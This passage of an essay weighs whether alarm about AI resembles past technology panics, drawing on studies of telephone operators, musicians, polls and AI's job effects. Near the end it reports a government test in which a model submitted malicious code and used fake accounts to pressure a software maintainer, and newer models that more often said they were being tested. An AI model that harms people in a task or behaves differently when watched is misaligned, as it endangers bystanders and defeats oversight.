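A long run of failed alarms can still reasonably raise the burden of proof, because nobody can investigate every prophecy, and precautions cost money and sometimes restrict freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts people because of a danger owes them more justification than a guess at its probability. A general feeling that AI is unnatural would not meet that standard, but a specific account of how a disaster could happen, supported by tests, might. The only way to find out is to examine the account.

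### Whether there would be time to adapt

The adaptation phase of Feifer's cycle depends on people surviving their mistakes and being able to correct them. A firm that chooses the wrong software can replace it, but people who lost control of a very capable AI system might not have a chance to correct the mistake.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer this objection without relying on past panics in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that people and institutions will absorb AI at their own pace, as they absorbed electricity and the internet. Feifer now uses their phrase, and this is the fuller argument behind it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

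Their first reason for expecting slow change is that a better AI model has little effect until someone builds products with it and people change their habits to use them. Factory owners gained little from electricity for decades, until they redesigned whole buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

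Their second reason is that dangerous systems should fail while the stakes are still low. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important. They mention a boat-racing program that kept circling to hit the same targets for points and never finished the course. That is very close to what Wiener had in mind, but they expect such systems to be more useless than dangerous. They would also control AI with audits, monitoring, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs.

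A system that behaved well in tests and badly once it had power would pass this kind of screening. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they call it an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. They class catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intentions, as a speculative risk. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the question.

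This is a much better argument for calm than a collection of clippings, because critics can check each step. But Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome, whereas people who worry about extinction mostly worry about something less likely and far worse. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project, disputes most of these steps. It argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, largely without waiting for their institutions. It treats AI companies as the most important users because they can immediately use new models for AI research. Alexander and his colleagues accept that controls will help for a while, but doubt that they would work against systems much more capable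 than people.

The AI Futures Project's writers also reject the category of speculative risk. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two responses to COVID-19. "Growthers" extrapolated from its rapid spread, while "base-raters" trusted that the world seldom changes quickly. The writers accuse Narayanan and Kapoor of repeating the base-raters' mistake of acting as if deep uncertainty meant safety. The comparison makes the writers' case look somewhat stronger than it is, since pandemics had happened before and the growthers had case counts to extrapolate from. But their point about uncertainty also applies to AI, because not knowing whether a risk is zero is no reason to treat it as zero.

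By November 2026 the two sides had moved closer on what AI might be able to do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, though they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents had written. Kapoor and his colleagues still expect human and organizational change to set the pace of AI's effects on society. But they also want a broad set of defences, with most attention to resilience, society's capacity to withstand shocks and recover. They would have little reason to ask for these defences if they thought the alarm about AI was just another moral panic.

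Some critics now accept the economic half of the normal-technology thesis but reject the half about danger. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) says Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong to doubt that the labour market will be unrecognizable by 2035, but it treats biological attack as the most concrete catastrophic risk. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) defends the normal-technology view against another such critic, who wants to restrict what AI companies can release. It favours building resilience by less drastic means, but concedes that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience.

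The critics have a point, because slow adoption protects people from only some dangers. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt AI gives its staff time to adjust, but its slow pace doesn't delay someone who uses a model to make a pathogen. Narayanan and Kapoor would try to stop that person by screening purchases of dangerous materials, which governments would have to set up before the attack.

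## What the record shows about past alarms, displaced workers and AI so far

### How often past alarms were false

Alexander suspected that nobody had counted false alarms against ignored dangers, but there is a partial count for alarms that led to regulation. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 report *Late lessons from early warnings*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases in which critics accused governments of regulating a danger that was minor or didn't exist. They searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk wasn't there.

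Only four of the 88 cases passed: a warning label on saccharin, extra corn planting against a blight that never returned, a mass vaccination against swine flu, and American regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation. About a third turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain. The evidence on another third was still unsettled. The rest failed for other reasons, for example because no regulator had acted.

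This doesn't mean that only 4 in 88 alarms are false, because Hansen and Tickner examined cases that critics had already called mistakes, not a sample of all alarms. They also left out scares that never led to regulation, including the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, although large studies have found no such link. And they looked only at health and the environment, which excluded fears about the phonograph and the teddy bear. Their count does show that people who collect foolish alarms often include ones that weren't foolish.

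The swine flu case also shows that base rates can mislead. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain resembling the 1918 virus, and one died. As far as officials knew, every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic. One adviser suggested making a vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger, but President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country and committed $135 million to producing the vaccine. About 40 million people received it, some of whom died as a result, and the epidemic never came. The experts were misled by an unbroken record of epidemics, and an unbroken record of false alarms could just as easily lead people to dismiss a real danger.

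The blogger algon33 goes further in *The Doomers Were Right* (2025), arguing that many of the predictions people now mock came true. Besides the coffee-house revolutionaries, the essay cites textile workers who lost their jobs to machines and people who memorized less once they had books. algon33 thinks the benefits outweighed the losses, but points out that our ancestors might think us poorer for no longer reciting poetry or singing together.

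The essay makes past predictions look more accurate than they were by weakening them. "Coffee shops will destroy society" is a much bigger claim than "coffee shops will help rebels to meet". algon33 also offers no measurements to show that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. But the essay exposes a weakness in Feifer's last phase. When people say they wouldn't go back, they show that they value what they gained, but they may still have lost something.

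When Feifer made a podcast episode about Sousa in 2017, the music historian Mark Katz told him that the number of amateur musicians and music teachers rose in the early years of recording, the opposite of what Sousa had predicted. But Katz also saw some truth in the fear that recordings would make performers sound more alike. Feifer answered that imitation is how a style gets better, and gave the band Nirvana as his example. He may be right, but his argument accepts that some variety was lost and holds that the loss was worth it.

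### Why old fears fade

Some fears fade without anyone settling whether they were justified. The psychologist Amy Orben was studying social media when she found a 1941 article by Mary Preston, a paediatrician who had concluded that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, describes what tends to happen in four stages:

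1. A new technology spreads, and people connect it with something that already worries them about the young.
2. Politicians gain attention by sharing the worry, and hand the problem to scientists.
3. Scientists have no theory to carry over from the last technology, so they start again with the same basic questions.
4. Before they have good answers, a newer technology draws everyone's attention, and the cycle restarts.

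Feifer retells this cycle in *Build for Tomorrow*, in a passage that the online magazine Future reprinted. He reports Orben's finding that technology use is about as weakly associated with young people's well-being as eating potatoes is. He then advises readers to write down each thing they expected to hate but came to love, so they can look back at it the next time they feel afraid.

Orben, however, argues that worry about radio ended because people moved on to television and comic books, not because research had reassured them. So the fact that most people have stopped worrying about a technology is poor evidence that it was harmless. She also criticizes studies that treat all children as one audience. A tiny average association could hide a larger effect on some of them. She expects someone to eventually invent a seriously harmful technology, and wants researchers to be quick enough to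 spot it.

### What happened to the musicians

Feifer later revised his Sousa episode and ended it with the bandmaster performing on the radio in 1929, delighted by telegrams from listeners. In *How to See Gain Where Others See Loss*, Feifer says that Sousa came round to recordings once he saw how much money he could make from them, and concludes that "nobody won in this story by looking backwards."

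But in 1909, three years after Sousa's essay, the US Congress had passed a Copyright Act that entitled composers to two cents for each recorded copy of a new piece. This was the kind of payment Sousa had campaigned for. Composers could gain from the phonograph partly because Congress had dealt with their complaint about it.

Musicians who played in cinemas had no compositions to earn royalties from. When studios learned to synchronize recorded sound with film in the late 1920s, a third of working musicians lost their jobs, by an estimate that Feifer himself quotes. Their union, the American Federation of Musicians, responded with a campaign of newspaper cartoons showing soulless robots playing music. Pessimists Archive's *When Hollywood Union Members Embraced Artificial Music* says the campaign cost $9 million in 2025 dollars. It adds that the union's Hollywood members were far from outraged,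 presumably because the studios there needed players to record the new soundtracks. That work was little help to cinema musicians in other parts of the country.

The union later went on strike, and its members refused to make records from 1 August 1942 until 11 November 1944, according to the University of Maryland's *The Recording Ban of 1942*. Feifer says the strike won them "a few more dollars" and had unintended consequences. Singers were still free to record, so they replaced the bandleaders as stars. Small record labels opened, and pop music began to displace the big bands.

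He is partly right about the consequences. According to a University of Oregon textbook, the strike did hasten the decline of the big bands, but the decline had already begun and the war contributed to it. He also understates what the strikers won. They didn't get the cinema jobs back, but more than 600 record labels agreed to pay a royalty on every record sold, according to History News Network's *When Musicians Went on Strike*. The royalties went into a fund that paid musicians to give free public concerts and was for decades the country's largest employer of musicians.

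Feifer grants in the episode that "loss is real". But his story follows a famous composer who did well, so it can't show how the average displaced musician fared.

### What happened to the telephone operators

Economists have also traced what happened to telephone operators. In 1920, this was one of the most common jobs for American women. Over the next twenty years, AT&T and its subsidiaries replaced most local operators in over half of the national network with mechanical switches, which let callers dial numbers directly. Because cities switched at different times, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, could compare 261 smaller cities that adopted dialling by 1940 with more than 2,500 that did not. They used census records to see what women in each group were doing.

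When a city switched, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. To find out what happened to the women who already had the job, Feigenbaum and Gross followed them from one census to the next. Many changed their names when they married, so the researchers traced them using family trees from a genealogy website. They also matched each operator with similar working women in her neighbourhood.

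Ten years later, operators in the cities that switched were worse off than operators elsewhere. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working. Among operators of all ages who still had jobs, automation had moved roughly one in ten into a lower-paying occupation. A small government survey from the time had similar results. A year after losing their jobs, 51 of 78 operators in two cities had found work, but many had been unemployed for a time and earned less than before.

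Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. They were as likely to have a job as earlier cohorts had been, because more of them became typists, secretaries or waitresses. Much of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before, and Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages had fallen significantly.

This supports Feifer's view that new jobs appear, but also the objection that they often go to other people. His cycle follows one person from panic to adaptation, whereas here the women who lost jobs were largely not the ones who got the new ones. Feigenbaum and Gross also found that displacement tended to outweigh new demand in manufacturing cities and in places where the Great Depression had weakened the economy.

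The automatic switchboard did only one job, so women could move into office work that no machine could yet do. AI may also be able to do much of the work that displaced workers would turn to next. But operators lost their jobs more suddenly than most workers are likely to lose theirs to AI.

### Whether people are getting used to AI

If AI follows Feifer's cycle, fear of it should ease as people get used to it. In the United States this hasn't happened yet. The Pew Research Center found that 37% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life in 2021, and 50% in 2025. Between 2023 and 2025, the share who had ever used ChatGPT roughly doubled, to 34%.

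More recent polls show no less concern. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026), and negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five.

These figures don't show that using AI makes people more afraid. Individual users may well grow calmer while the news alarms other people, and the 2023 paper on technologies people didn't grow up with found that experience reduces one kind of fear. Feifer gives no timetable for the four phases, so he could also say that it is still early, and almost any poll result would fit them. The polls do suggest that panic and adaptation can go on together for years.

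They also mix different fears. Someone who says AI is moving too fast may be thinking of homework, a job or human extinction. In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Using a chatbot every day might reassure people that they can cope, but they learn very little from it about that danger.

### Whether AI is already costing jobs

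The evidence on jobs is mixed. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US calculated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, as Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs and names AI as a possible cause. The gap could also come from higher interest rates or from companies hiring too many people just after the pandemic.

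Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, had better data for isolating AI's effects. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that seemed especially exposed to chatbots, and linked the answers to official records. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out all but small effects. But their surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when AI models were much weaker than they are now.

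Both results could be right, since a company that uses AI may keep its existing staff, pay them as before and recruit fewer graduates. Newcomers would then bear much of the loss, the reverse of what happened to the telephone operators. How bad this is for them depends on what they do instead. The 4.4 million jobs added elsewhere only partly make up for the office jobs that were never created if they pay less.

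### Whether AI behaves like earlier technologies

Companies can take a long time to automate, even when they have a lot to gain. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) asked why AT&T took nearly a century to mechanize its switchboards. Mechanical switching dates from the 1880s, and operators at one time made up more than half of AT&T's workforce, yet the company began replacing them only in the late 1910s. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this sort of delay with AI, and Feifer saw it at Fetch.

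AI companies may be an exception. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, examined internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

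Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, so AI is not the first technology to help improve itself. But Feifer's microwave example is a poor match for a doubling in the pace of AI progress within about a year. Law firms and hospitals won't necessarily change twice as fast, though their slowness offers little protection against a catastrophe.

AI can also do harm in a way that a phonograph could not. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, described a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from that July. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, the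 model attacked just as often. Yet when the institute asked it separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful.

The institute ran the test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, so the result doesn't show how often the model would do this in ordinary use. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that this is how things should go, since testers found a fault before it did serious damage. Newer Claude models also attacked less often, but they more often said that they were being tested. That makes it harder to tell whether they would behave as well outside a test, a problem that people who bought a phonograph didn't have.

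### Whether opposition stops technologies

Feifer holds that people always oppose innovation but rarely stop it. Recorded music supports his view. A musicians' strike of more than two years didn't end recording, and during a second strike in 1948, Jo Stafford and Gordon MacRae released a song in which a voice told listeners they would hear no musical instruments.

Nuclear power in the United States may be a weaker case against Feifer than it looks. Utilities stopped ordering new plants in the years around the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, but Hansen and Tickner argue that money mattered more than fear. By late 1975, utilities had already put off 122 of 191 planned projects and cancelled nine, because borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected.

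Food irradiation is a clearer example of restriction. It kills germs and helps food keep longer, and Hansen and Tickner found that fears about consumers' health were unfounded, but the US Food and Drug Administration was reluctant to allow it. Feifer could use this as an example of regulators holding back something useful, but it also shows that regulators are able to hold a technology back.

Opponents more often change a technology than stop it. Records stayed on sale after the musicians won their royalties, and bacon stayed on sale after producers changed how they cured it. In the 1970s, scientists found that the nitrites used to cure bacon could form substances that cause cancer. Banning nitrites would have raised the risk of botulism, so in 1978 the US Department of Agriculture required producers to use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C or a similar compound. Within about a year,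 nearly all bacon had no measurable amounts of the harmful substances.

Orben cites David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's harms are obvious, society has built so much around it that control has become "very difficult, expensive and slow". Because many people already rely on AI, this argument supports part of Feifer's claim that it is too late to stop AI. The argument is also a reason to act early on each new model.
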